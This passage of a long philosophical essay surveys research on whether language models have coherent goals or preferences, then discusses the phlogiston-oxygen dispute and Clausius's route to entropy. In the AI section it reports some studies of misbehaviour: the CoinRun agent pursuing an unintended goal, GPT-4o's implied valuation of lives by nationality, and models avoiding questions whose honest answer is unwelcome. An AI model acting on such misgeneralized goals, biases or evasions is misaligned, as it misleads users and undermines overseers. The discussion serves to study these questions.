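But the preferences weren't fixed. When Gemma was prompted to be evil, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with its usual ones (−0.15). The direction found in the ordinary assistant still predicted the evil persona's choices to some extent (0.24). The personas seem to share some of the machinery for ranking tasks but rank them differently. If a single agent with its own goals were playing all the personas, one would expect to find a single set of preferences behind them, and the researchers found no clear sign of one.

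### Drives and quasi-desires

Personas are only one sort of context. Gilg and colleagues could also shift a model's choices toward tasks about cheese by adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt. It may be simpler to describe such a model by its drives, meaning tendencies that particular inputs switch on and that share no fixed end. Drives would explain why the Kimi model disclosed surveillance to a company's board far more often than to a regulator, which is odd if its single goal was to stop the surveillance. But a list of drives predicts little about situations it doesn't cover. Knowing a system's goal lets us predict what it will do when its usual route to that goal is blocked, which is often what safety researchers most want to know.

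The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the concept of quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire for something if we can make sense of its behavior by interpreting it as wanting that thing, whether or not it really does. Chalmers attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the computer it runs on. The entities in two conversations with the same model can therefore have opposite quasi-desires without contradiction, just as two people can have opposite desires.

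The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Saying that a system quasi-desires something therefore commits us to little, which is useful for researchers who want to study behavior without first settling whether machines have minds. But the prefix "quasi-" changes only the verb, so they still have to describe what the system quasi-desires in the same vocabulary as before.

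Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, while people remain the source of its objectives. The term is a sensible reminder of who is responsible. It doesn't fit goal misgeneralization very well, though, because the CoinRun agent pursued something nobody had specified.

### Evidence that preferences are coherent

A system whose choices contradict one another is hard to describe by any goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such contradictions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome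 has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If this formula fits a model's answers well, a single ranking with some random variation can account for them. The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

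The rankings could also contain preferences that nobody had put there on purpose. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that its ranking changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, or put pages of code before the questions.

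Their method has a weakness when two outcomes are close. Models then often give the same answer, "A" or "B", whichever order the outcomes are listed in. The researchers count this as indifference, and show that doing so makes the utilities fit the other answers better. But a model that had simply failed to compare the options might answer the same way.

A bigger problem is that these preferences may belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model itself. The team also put "You are Joe Biden" and similar instructions before the questions. The utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. So one instruction can give a model a quite different ranking. We would therefore expect coherent preferences both from a model with its own values and from one that is good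 at staying in character.

### Tests with something at stake

A model gives up nothing by choosing between imaginary kayaks. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models in a game where they were told to maximize their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, choosing 3 earned the most points but brought a penalty, such as deletion or more human oversight, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. A model that cared about both the points and the consequence should switch at some level of severity. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only 5 showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

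These results are weaker evidence of incoherence than they look. The instructions set the goal of maximizing points, so a model that ignored an implausible threat of deletion was consistently following them. The erratic switching in many of the other cases is harder to dismiss.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices slightly more real by having 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. More capable models again had fewer cycles. For questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and it was still −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favored either the first or the second option listed. For professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that coherence grows with capability is therefore fairly good for questions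 but weak for professional tasks.

Some of the preferences are easy to name. Models more often chose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Others are harder to name. When Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, 84% of the essays were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and silence. The team then wrote questions that would elicit similar essays, and nearly every model preferred these to every category of question that people had asked. They call the preference "leisure"-seeking, in quotation marks. The label is a placeholder for the finding that models choose to write what they would write anyway. This could be enjoyment in some sense, or a tendency to pick whichever prompt leads to the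 model's most probable text. The team acknowledges that models may be responding to some other feature that happens to go with the labels.

People usually work harder for things they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do too in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They estimated how each model ranked a set of outcomes, then told it that success at a task would lead to an outcome from the top or bottom of its ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been promised. Models did not produce better work when promised an outcome they ranked highly. Perhaps they didn't believe the promises, or were already doing their best. If neither is the case, the rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes, but not what motivates their actions.

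A model's choices may be a better guide to its preferences than its statements about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. Some of the inconsistency in stated preferences may also come from trouble with numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models how much a given person would pay for various items, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results don't show that they lacked preferences of their own.

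### Keeping, revising or dropping "goal"

The evidence so far weakens the case for keeping the concept of a goal as it is. Gemma's usual ranking of tasks poorly predicted its ranking when it played an evil character, and promising a model a reward from the top of its ranking had no visible effect on its work. The case would be strong if a ranking measured under one persona predicted what a model chose and how hard it worked under others.

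If a model's preferences are stable within a persona or a conversation but not across them, that favors revising the concept of a goal. We would still talk about goals but attribute them to the character or the conversation instead of the model. Most of the current evidence points this way. We might also have to split "goal" into several terms. In people, the same desire usually determines both what we choose and how much effort we make, so one word covers both. If further experiments confirm that choice and effort are not linked this way in language models, we will need separate words for them.

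Dropping the concept of goals would make sense if some rival description predicted a system's behavior better, even within a single persona, or if the internal states that drive behavior didn't divide into anything like beliefs and desires. A possible hint of the second comes from Gilg and colleagues' experiments, where the direction that tracked preferences also distinguished true statements from false ones. The most likely explanation, though, is that an assistant trained to be honest ranks true statements higher, which is an ordinary preference. The case for a new vocabulary would be much stronger if a network used the same state to represent both that something is true and that it is good.

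Critics would also need a rival theory that predicts more than it explains away. Chemists tolerated the faults of phlogiston theory until they had a better theory of burning, and nobody yet has a theory that can predict, without referring to goals, what an AI system will do when its usual route is blocked.

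## How chemists compared oxygen with phlogiston

By the 1780s chemists had a rival to phlogiston theory that classified substances in the opposite way. Supporters of phlogiston thought that iron was a compound and rust a simpler substance, while Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who led the other side, thought that iron was simple and rust was the compound. Under Kuhn's no-overlap principle, nobody could accept both classifications at once. Yet the two sides repeated each other's experiments and argued about the results for some twenty years, and most of them eventually agreed. Their argument is therefore a fair test of whether people whose concepts conflict can still pick out the same things and choose between theories.

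### Two theories of burning

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl took the word "phlogiston" from the Greek for "combustible". He believed that everything that burns contains phlogiston and loses it in burning. He thought that a metal heated in air also loses its phlogiston, leaving a dull powder called a calx, and that rusting is a slower form of the same process. Heating a calx with charcoal usually turns it back into shiny metal. Stahl thought this happened because charcoal is full of phlogiston and gives some to the calx.

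Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) describe Stahl's evidence for phlogiston in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*. When Stahl melted tin, an ash formed on its surface, but if he stirred in a little oil or fat, the ash became tin again. When he combined vitriolic acid (our sulfuric acid) with powdered charcoal, he got sulfur, which burns easily, although the acid doesn't burn at all. Something inflammable seemed to have passed from the charcoal to the acid. That was a reasonable conclusion at the time, though we would now say that oxygen passed from the acid to the charcoal. The theory also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air in the jar can hold only so much phlogiston. Lavoisier conceded that Stahl's hypothesis explained burning and calcination "in a very nice manner".

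Lavoisier proposed that a burning substance combines with part of the air, which he named oxygen, rather than releasing phlogiston. On his theory, a calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal restores the metal by taking the oxygen away. Schools still teach this part of his theory, but not his view that heat is a weightless fluid called caloric. He thought oxygen gas was a compound of caloric and an "oxygen base". When something burns, he argued, the base joins the fuel and the caloric escapes, which makes the fire hot. He also believed that oxygen was the ingredient that makes acids acidic.

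Lavoisier's theories of combustion and acids both had problems from the start, as Chang shows in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*. Gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. It uses oxygen already in the solid powder, which should have had little caloric to release. Burning charcoal produces a gas, which should have retained the caloric, yet the fire is hot. Lavoisier was confident that chemists would one day extract oxygen from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), but it contains none. Nobody could observe caloric any more directly than phlogiston, so anyone who rejected phlogiston as an imaginary substance should have rejected caloric too.

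### The gas from red mercury calx

On August 1, 1774, the English clergyman Joseph Priestley used a lens twelve inches across to focus sunlight on some red calx of mercury. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints his account. The calx was in a vessel full of liquid mercury, turned upside down in a basin of mercury so that any gas would collect at the top. The calx readily gave off a gas. Water didn't absorb it, and a candle burned in it with "a remarkably vigorous flame", which Priestley couldn't explain. That October, in Paris, he told Lavoisier and several other chemists about it.

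Priestley misidentified the gas twice. At first he took it for a form of "nitrous air", our nitrous oxide, in which candles also burn brightly. In March 1775 he tried a test he had invented for how fit air is to breathe. He added nitric oxide, which combines with the breathable part of a sample, and measured how much the volume shrank. The gas shrank about as much as ordinary air, so he decided it was ordinary air. A week later he put a mouse in two ounce-measures of it. He expected a mouse to last a quarter of an hour in that much ordinary air, but this one lasted half an hour, and it revived when he held it to the fire. When he tested the gas the mouse had been breathing, it was still better than fresh air. He came to think of the gas as air with unusually little phlogiston, which could therefore take up more from a candle or a mouse, and called it "dephlogisticated air".

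Lavoisier also made the second of these mistakes. He wrote two versions of his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, about three years apart. In between, he realized that the gas from the calx was only one component of common air, and in the later version he called it the "healthiest and purest part of air". So two chemists with opposite theories made the same error about the same gas, and further work led both to correct it.

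Henry Cavendish, a very precise English experimenter, gave the clearest phlogiston account of the experiment. He thought that dephlogisticated air was water without its phlogiston. The table compares the account in his *Experiments on Air* (1784) with Lavoisier's.

| What happens | Cavendish | Lavoisier |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury heated in air becomes a red powder | Mercury loses some phlogiston and gains water | Mercury combines with oxygen |
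| Stronger heat drives a gas out of the powder | The water leaves without its phlogiston, as dephlogisticated air | The oxygen leaves with caloric, as oxygen gas |
| Liquid mercury reappears | Mercury has its phlogiston back | Mercury has lost its oxygen |
| A candle burns brightly in the gas | The gas takes phlogiston from the candle | The candle takes oxygen from the gas and releases caloric |

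Either man could have accepted everything in the first column. Cavendish also saw why experiments would have trouble deciding between the other two. Let W stand for water, φ for phlogiston and D for dephlogisticated air. Cavendish's view was that D = W − φ, so for any substance X,

X + D = X + (W − φ) = (X − φ) + W

Adding dephlogisticated air to a metal amounts to removing its phlogiston and adding water. To tell the two apart, a chemist would have to move phlogiston from one body to another and be sure that no water went with it, and Cavendish knew no way to do that. He concluded that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest".

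Cavendish stayed with phlogiston because it was the established theory and explained things at least as well as Lavoisier's. He had another reason, which he admitted might not impress many people. Burning reduces plants to water and a couple of gases. On the phlogiston theory, a plant is made of those substances plus phlogiston, while on Lavoisier's it is made of them minus some oxygen. Since plants are so varied, Cavendish thought they were more likely to be the more complicated mixture, the one with phlogiston.

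Cavendish stated Lavoisier's theory in the old vocabulary, writing that according to it, water consists of inflammable air (hydrogen) united to dephlogisticated air (oxygen). Taken literally, this is confused, because "dephlogisticated" means stripped of phlogiston, and Lavoisier didn't believe phlogiston existed. But readers still understood it, because "dephlogisticated air" was also simply a name for the gas. This is some evidence that the two theories were largely commensurable, at least where the gases were concerned. Chang also considers it debatable whether differences of meaning mattered much in this dispute.

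### What the scales could settle

Chemists knew long before Lavoisier that a metal gains weight when it turns to calx, although a familiar story is that weighing refuted phlogiston. The gain is odd if the metal is losing phlogiston, and Blumenthal and Ladyman report several attempts to explain it. Stahl suggested at one point that a calx is heavier because it is denser, although Robert Boyle had known that it is less dense. In 1764 Chardenon proposed that phlogiston makes things lighter. A critic answered that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravity would oppose Chardenon.

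By the 1780s phlogiston's supporters had a much better explanation for the weight gain. They said, as Cavendish did, that the metal loses phlogiston but also absorbs something heavier. The weight gain therefore showed that something joins the metal, but it didn't rule out that something also leaves.

In 1783 Priestley did an experiment that seemed to prove phlogiston's supporters right. He heated calx of lead in inflammable air, in a jar standing over water. The calx turned into lead, the gas disappeared and the water rose to take its place. Priestley concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston and that the lead had absorbed it.

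Lavoisier found another explanation in Cavendish's own work. In 1781 Cavendish had burned inflammable air with common air in a glass cylinder eight feet long, and collected more than 135 grains of what seemed to be pure water. Lavoisier inferred that water is a compound of oxygen and inflammable air, which he renamed hydrogen. By this account, the calx in Priestley's jar had lost its oxygen, which combined with the hydrogen to form water. Nobody had noticed this water because the jar was standing in water. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

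This was less decisive than it sounds. Chang points out that Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, because oxygen was supposed to make acids, and had tried repeatedly to collect one. He developed his theory of water afterwards to fix this problem. Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory, in which inflammable air is water with extra phlogiston, also implied that water would form in Priestley's jar, and Priestley adopted it.

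*Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes a public demonstration that Lavoisier staged in 1785. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings and collected the inflammable air (hydrogen) that came out. The weight the barrel gained plus the weight of the gas equaled the weight of the water that had disappeared. Lavoisier announced that a pound of water consisted of 0.86866273 pound of oxygen and 0.13133727 pound of hydrogen. Many of those present were convinced. Some of phlogiston's supporters rightly doubted the precision of these figures, as the modern ones are about 0.888 and 0.112. But the weights did roughly balance, which gave chemists a reason to track reactions by weight. That approach suited Lavoisier's theory better than the phlogiston theory, because it was unclear whether phlogiston weighed anything.

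### The new names of 1787

In 1787 Lavoisier and three colleagues, Claude-Louis Berthollet, Antoine François de Fourcroy and Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, published a new system of chemical names. The new names were based on what a substance was made of, whereas older names were often based on where it came from or what it looked like. The calx of mercury, for example, became an oxide of mercury. Boantza and Gal, in *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, quote the reformers' boast that "by a single word" readers could tell which combustible substance a compound contained and whether that substance was combined with the acidifying principle.

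This was convenient for people who accepted the theory, but others could hardly write about chemistry without seeming to agree with Lavoisier. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who thought it was too early for a verdict, resented a vocabulary that forced one on him. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared radiation and described it in terms of caloric. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised him to write "radiant heat" instead, because "caloric" would suggest that he had adopted a system "which you have probably never examined". Herschel was happy to change it and said that "radiant heat" expressed his meaning extremely well.

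Some people adopted the new words but still believed in phlogiston. James St John, who translated the reform into English in 1788, accepted that phlogiston doesn't leave burning bodies. But he insisted that it exists as the substance of heat, and thought it made no difference whether people called it phlogiston, caloric or fire. Fourcroy, who had helped to write the new system, held much the same view.

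### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

Lavoisier learned from Priestley's report about the mouse, even though nothing fit the definition of "dephlogisticated air", because air never contained any phlogiston to remove. If a term refers only to what fits its definition, the report wasn't about anything, and Lavoisier couldn't have learned from it. Philosophers have therefore looked for a better account of how the term worked.

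According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word for a kind of stuff gets its reference from samples. Someone applies the word to a sample, and other speakers pick it up from them. The word then refers only to stuff of the same kind as the sample, and to all of it, whatever anybody believes about it. Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, when nobody knew what water was made of. On this theory, Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" likewise referred to oxygen, because his jar contained oxygen, and he was wrong about what it was.

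The weak point is the phrase "the same kind of stuff", because one sample belongs to many kinds. Priestley's gas consisted of molecules with two oxygen atoms each, while ozone molecules have three. Ozone is the same element but a different gas, and pointing to the jar did not settle whether ozone would count as the same kind.

The causal theory has even more trouble with "phlogiston", which began as a placeholder. If the word referred to whatever causes burning, it might have referred to oxygen all along, which neither side would have accepted. If it referred to what people pointed at, Priestley was talking about hydrogen in 1783, but hydrogen isn't what escapes from burning sulfur. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) allows that some of phlogiston theory's central terms can count as referring, and that the theory partly described the real causal structure of the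 world. But it concludes that philosophers shouldn't rest their case for scientific realism on whether old terms referred.

In *Implications of Incommensurability* (1983), the philosopher Philip Kitcher responded to Kuhn's remark that communication between the two sides of a scientific revolution is "inevitably partial". Kitcher proposed that what a term refers to can change from one use to the next. When Priestley wrote that a mouse had thrived in dephlogisticated air, the best explanation of his wording is that he was talking about the gas in the vessel, which was oxygen. When he wrote that dephlogisticated air is what remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he meant whatever fits that description, and nothing does. A modern reader can therefore accept the first statement and reject the second.

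Kuhn replied that Priestley used a single word for a reason. If we translate it as "oxygen" in one sentence and treat it as referring to nothing in the next, we lose the connection between them, and many of Priestley's arguments depended on that connection. An argument fails if its key word changes reference halfway through. Kitcher's method also relies on hindsight. We can sort Priestley's sentences because we know about oxygen, but his contemporaries had to decide what to believe without that knowledge.

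Chang takes a third approach in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change* (2011), finding the continuity in shared procedures. Priestley, Lavoisier and a chemist today can all heat red mercury calx, collect the gas and see a candle flare up in it. Even if they disagree about everything else, they share the term's operational meaning, the part of its meaning fixed by the procedures for producing, detecting or measuring the thing it names.

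Cavendish measured what later chemists called the oxygen content of air, while thinking of it as the degree to which air was phlogisticated. He improved Priestley's breathability test and gave it a scale, on which common air scored 1 and air with no breathable part scored 0. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016) report in *Air and Water* that he tested the air of London and Kensington on sixty days, in some 500 trials, and found no variation. One sample of dephlogisticated air scored 4.8. If common air is 1/4.8 as rich as that sample, the breathable part makes up 20.83% of common air. Later chemists translated Cavendish's results into the same figure for oxygen, and the modern value is 20.95%.

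Chang's account also handles a problem with Lavoisier's own vocabulary. Lavoisier's "oxygen" doesn't mean what ours does, though we tend to assume it does. His word named the oxygen base, a substance he thought made acids acidic and became a gas only by combining with caloric, a heat fluid. Modern chemistry has no such substance. The base isn't our oxygen gas, which he thought was a compound of the base and caloric. It isn't quite our oxygen atom either, because atoms don't need a heat fluid to form a gas and don't generate acidity. Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" named the gas, so in this respect it is closer to what a hospital means by oxygen.

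Procedures alone don't settle what a term refers to, though, or whether it refers to anything. A candle burns brightly in both nitrous oxide and oxygen, so Priestley confused the two and needed several tests to tell them apart. Today most oxygen comes from liquefied air, and we know only through theory that it is the substance Priestley got from mercury. Chemists also had procedures for phlogiston. In *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, the historian Mi Gyung Kim (2008) argues that it was as real to French chemists as any other substance, partly because they obtained it through laboratory operations. If shared procedures guaranteed that a term referred to something, "phlogiston" would refer to something just as "oxygen" does.

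Chang's account is still the most useful of the three to someone in the middle of such a dispute, because it doesn't require knowing which theory will win. It explains how rivals can work on the same gas, but we also need something like the causal theory's claim that a sample has a nature of its own to explain why one of them was wrong about it.

### Whether the switch was quick and rational

Kitcher argued in a 1993 book that the evidence rightly decided the dispute. By the mid-1780s, he thought, Lavoisier could explain far more of the experimental results than any version of phlogiston theory could. His main example of the difficulties phlogiston theorists faced is the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, who held that inflammable and dephlogisticated air combine into water at high temperatures and into fixed air (carbon dioxide) at low ones. Kirwan gave up phlogiston theory in 1791, explaining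 that he knew of no clear experiment in which fixed air formed that way.

Chang objects that Kirwan's theory wasn't the only one available, and that Cavendish's didn't have its complications. He also thinks that Kitcher examined the failures of phlogiston much more closely than those of caloric and the acid theory. Chang thinks the evidence left room for reasonable people to disagree, and many did. He lists 24 chemists and other men of science who never gave up phlogiston, stayed undecided, or turned against Lavoisier later. He argues that a slower change, which had begun before Lavoisier, finally kept phlogiston from returning, as chemists came to think of substances as built from stable components that they could track by weight.

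His favorable view of Cavendish is open to dispute. Blumenthal and Ladyman find many internal inconsistencies in Cavendish's theory and in Priestley's. They conclude that every major late version of phlogiston theory either reached an impasse or included something that even other supporters rejected. They rely only on facts and reasoning that chemists had at the time, so their conclusion doesn't depend on hindsight.

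Kusch criticizes Chang's list of dissenters. Three of them had died by 1786, but the textbook that supposedly failed to persuade them was published in 1789. Another, Berthollet, had reservations about the acid theory but was one of Lavoisier's closest allies. A list of dissenters also shows little unless we know how many people accepted the system. In France, 45 authors had accepted the central parts of Lavoisier's system by 1789, 24 more did so in the 1790s, and only 6 (8%) continued to resist. Acceptance took five to ten years longer in other countries.

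Kusch also thinks that chemists had good reasons for choosing a side besides the experiments themselves, such as whose earlier results had held up. These reasons mattered most when the two sides couldn't agree on what had happened in an experiment. German chemists had such a dispute over red mercury calx between 1790 and 1793. Several of phlogiston's supporters claimed that fresh calx gives off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water from the air. Lavoisier's supporters in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and always got oxygen. Their opponents then granted that oxygen came off, but said it came from the absorbed water. They claimed that perfectly dry calx would yield none, so whenever oxygen appeared, they could say the calx hadn't been dry enough.

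The sociologist Harry Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. People can't agree on the right result until they agree on who did the experiment properly, and they can't agree on that until they know the right result. Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock in 1793. He used calx that his opponents had sent him, and offered to send them some of his own. In front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students, he showed that the gas weighed as much as the calx had lost, and resistance collapsed within months.

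Hermbstädt and his opponents disagreed about whether mercury was an element, but they could send each other red mercury calx and agree on which substance it was. Together with Kirwan's decision to give up phlogiston, this is good evidence that people with conflicting concepts can choose between theories for reasons that both sides recognize. It doesn't show that everyone should have switched as soon as Lavoisier published. In 1784 Cavendish could reasonably have accepted either theory, but a German chemist ten years later would have had a hard time defending phlogiston.

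### A mistaken name and a useful mistake

"Oxygen" comes from the Greek for "acid-generator". The English translator of Lavoisier's *Elements of Chemistry* wrote of "oxygen or the acidifying principle", as if these were two names for one thing. Cavendish had objected in 1784 that this theory of acids didn't seem to fit muriatic acid. The English chemist Humphry Davy later persuaded chemists that muriatic acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, which ended the theory. The word survived because chemists could recognize oxygen in many ways that didn't involve acids, and few people who use it now think of its origin.

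The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele, who discovered chlorine, called it "dephlogisticated muriatic acid", and Lavoisier's followers called it "oxygenated muriatic acid". Each name was based on a theory of what the gas was made of, and both theories were wrong, because chlorine is an element. Davy named it after its yellow-green color, so no later discovery about its composition could make the name misleading.

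"Phlogiston" was also a coined word, and it was productive for decades. Chemists used it to explain burning, rusting and breathing in the same way. Priestley used it to predict that lead calx would turn to metal in inflammable air, which it did. He and Scheele identified several new gases while thinking in terms of phlogiston. In *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, Schurz and Votsis find substantial structural continuity between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Many old statements remain roughly true if we replace "gives up phlogiston" with "takes up oxygen". The word would have passed Hewitt and colleagues' test for a successful neologism, which is that it stays useful in new situations.

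Chemists never agreed on what phlogiston was. According to Best (2015), who translated Lavoisier's attack on the theory in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I*, Lavoisier complained that French chemists had replaced Stahl's original idea with incompatible systems, which contradicted themselves on points such as phlogiston's weight and whether it could pass through glass. Kirwan thought it was inflammable air, and St John thought it was the matter of heat. Fourcroy said there were nearly as many kinds of phlogiston as defenders of it. Cavendish, by contrast, got the same result with oxygen from different sources. He obtained the gas, then called dephlogisticated air, from mercury compounds and from plant leaves, and when he exploded either kind with enough inflammable air, he was left with what seemed to be pure water.

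A new name for an AI system's goal could be useful in the way "phlogiston" was. It could help researchers predict the system's choices in many tests without referring to any single thing that drives them. Before trusting such a name, researchers would want unrelated methods, such as behavioral tests and measurements of the system's internal states, to agree. If the methods kept agreeing, the name could stay in use even if researchers had been wrong about what the goal was, as "oxygen" did despite Lavoisier's mistake about acids.

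## How entropy was defined before it was named

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius published the ratio behind entropy in 1854 and named it in 1865. The ratio is heat divided by temperature, both of which people already knew how to measure. Chemists, by contrast, used the words "phlogiston" and "oxygen" for years while they argued about what the words referred to. Entropy is therefore a good test of whether someone can build a new concept from old ones and some mathematics, without having to learn it from within as Kuhn's students learned "force" and "mass".

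### Carnot's engine and Joule's heat

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of heat. He thought of heat as caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier had used to explain fire, and assumed that it is never destroyed. On this view, heat drives a steam engine the way falling water drives a mill. It does work as it passes from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and all of it reaches the condenser. Carnot concluded that the work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else.

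In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate. Lowering a 772-pound weight by one foot releases enough energy to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. If heat can also turn back into work, an engine must use up some of its heat, contrary to Carnot's assumption. The historian C. W. Smith notes that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was exchanging ideas with Joule from 1847, and that Clausius responded in 1850 to a paper Thomson had written on Carnot's theory.

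Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion but dropped the conservation of heat. He said an engine turns part of its heat into work and passes the rest to something colder. To replace the dropped assumption, he proposed that heat can't pass by itself from a colder body to a warmer one, which was the first version of the second law of thermodynamics. The first law is that energy is conserved. Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti (2015), in *Clausius' Disgregation*, point out that Carnot's theorem survived the false theory of heat that Carnot had based it on.

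Physicists now understood that an engine turned some heat into work and let other heat flow from a hot body to a cold one. The first law dealt only with the conversion of heat into work, and physicists had no common measure for these two different processes.

### Equivalence values, 1854

Clausius noticed that converting heat into work and moving heat between hot and cold bodies can each undo the other. If friction has turned some work into heat, a perfect engine can turn that heat back into work, but only if some other heat flows from hot to cold in the process. The same engine run backward moves that other heat back from cold to hot, but turns work into heat as it does so. In *The Mechanical Theory of Heat*, an 1867 collection of his papers, Clausius called two changes equivalent if they can replace each other in this way. He looked for a number, the "equivalence value", that would be the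 same for both.

The exchange rate between the two changes had to be the same for every perfect engine. If one engine needed less falling heat than another to produce the same work, someone could run the thrifty one forward and the other backward. The work would cancel out, and heat would have moved from cold to hot with no other change, which Clausius's principle forbids. From this he derived two formulas:

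- work turns into an amount of heat Q at temperature T: Q/T
- heat Q passes from temperature T₁ to temperature T₂: Q/T₂ − Q/T₁

The opposite changes have the same values with a minus sign. T is the absolute temperature, which starts at about −273°C and which physicists now measure in kelvins (K). Clausius at first wrote T for an unknown function of temperature, then used a hypothesis about how gases absorb heat to work out which function it was.

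With these formulas he could calculate how much of one change was needed to offset another. If 1,000 joules of heat pass from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, the change has a value of 1,000/300 − 1,000/400, or about 0.83 joules per kelvin. Turning 300 joules of heat at 360 K into work has a value of −300/360, or about −0.83. The first change is therefore just enough to offset the second, and no engine can use it to turn more than 300 joules of heat at 360 K into work.

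This balance holds only if the engine's cycle is reversible, meaning that temperatures and forces are so nearly equal throughout that a tiny change would reverse the process. Real engines only approach this limit. Their values add up to more than zero, and Clausius called the excess an uncompensated transformation. His examples were friction, the conduction of heat, and air rushing from a full vessel into an empty one. In the last case the amount of heat stays the same, but returning the air to the first vessel requires turning some work into heat.

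### Disgregation, 1862

The 1854 rule covered only complete cycles, in which the engine's steam or air ends up as it began. It did not directly apply to ice that had melted or a gas that had expanded and stayed that way. Clausius also found it too abstract and wanted to know its physical cause. He believed that heat was the motion of a body's particles and that it always loosened the connections between them.

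In 1862 he introduced a quantity for this loosening and called it disgregation. A liquid has more of it than a solid, and a gas has more than a liquid. It isn't simply the distance between particles, because water is denser than ice although melting increases the disgregation. Clausius defined a small change in disgregation, dZ, as

dZ = dL/T

where dL is the work that heat does in rearranging the particles, if it does as much as it can. This includes the work it does against the forces between the particles. In an ideal gas there are no such forces, and disgregation increases with the logarithm of the volume. Doubling the volume of one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) adds 5.76 joules per kelvin. With this new quantity Clausius could finally state the second law for changes that aren't cycles.

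Clausius had to assume that the heat actually present in a body depends only on its temperature, and he expected other physicists to dislike this assumption. A kilogram of ice and a kilogram of water at the same temperature would then contain the same amount of heat, although melting the ice takes a great deal of heat. Clausius answered that this heat stops being heat because it is used to rearrange the particles. He admitted that he had put off publishing the theory because this consequence was so at odds with accepted ideas.

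### Entropy, 1865

Three years later he found a simpler route. Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations* (1865), went back to the rule that the values of Q/T add up to zero over any reversible cycle. A hiker who returns to the same hut has gone up exactly as far as down, whatever the path, and that is why we can give the hut an altitude. We can't assign a body an amount of absorbed heat in the same way, because the heat it takes to get from one state to another depends on the route. But if we divide each bit of heat by the temperature at which the body absorbs it, the total comes out the same for every reversible route. It therefore measures a property of the body's present state, which Clausius called S:

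dS = dQ/T

Here dQ is a small amount of heat that the body absorbs in a reversible change. To find the difference in S between two states, we choose any reversible route from one to the other and add up dQ/T along the way. For example, melting a kilogram of ice at 273 K takes about 334,000 joules, so the water has about 1,220 joules per kelvin more entropy than the ice. Clausius could now calculate such differences from tables of measured heats, without knowing anything about the forces between particles.

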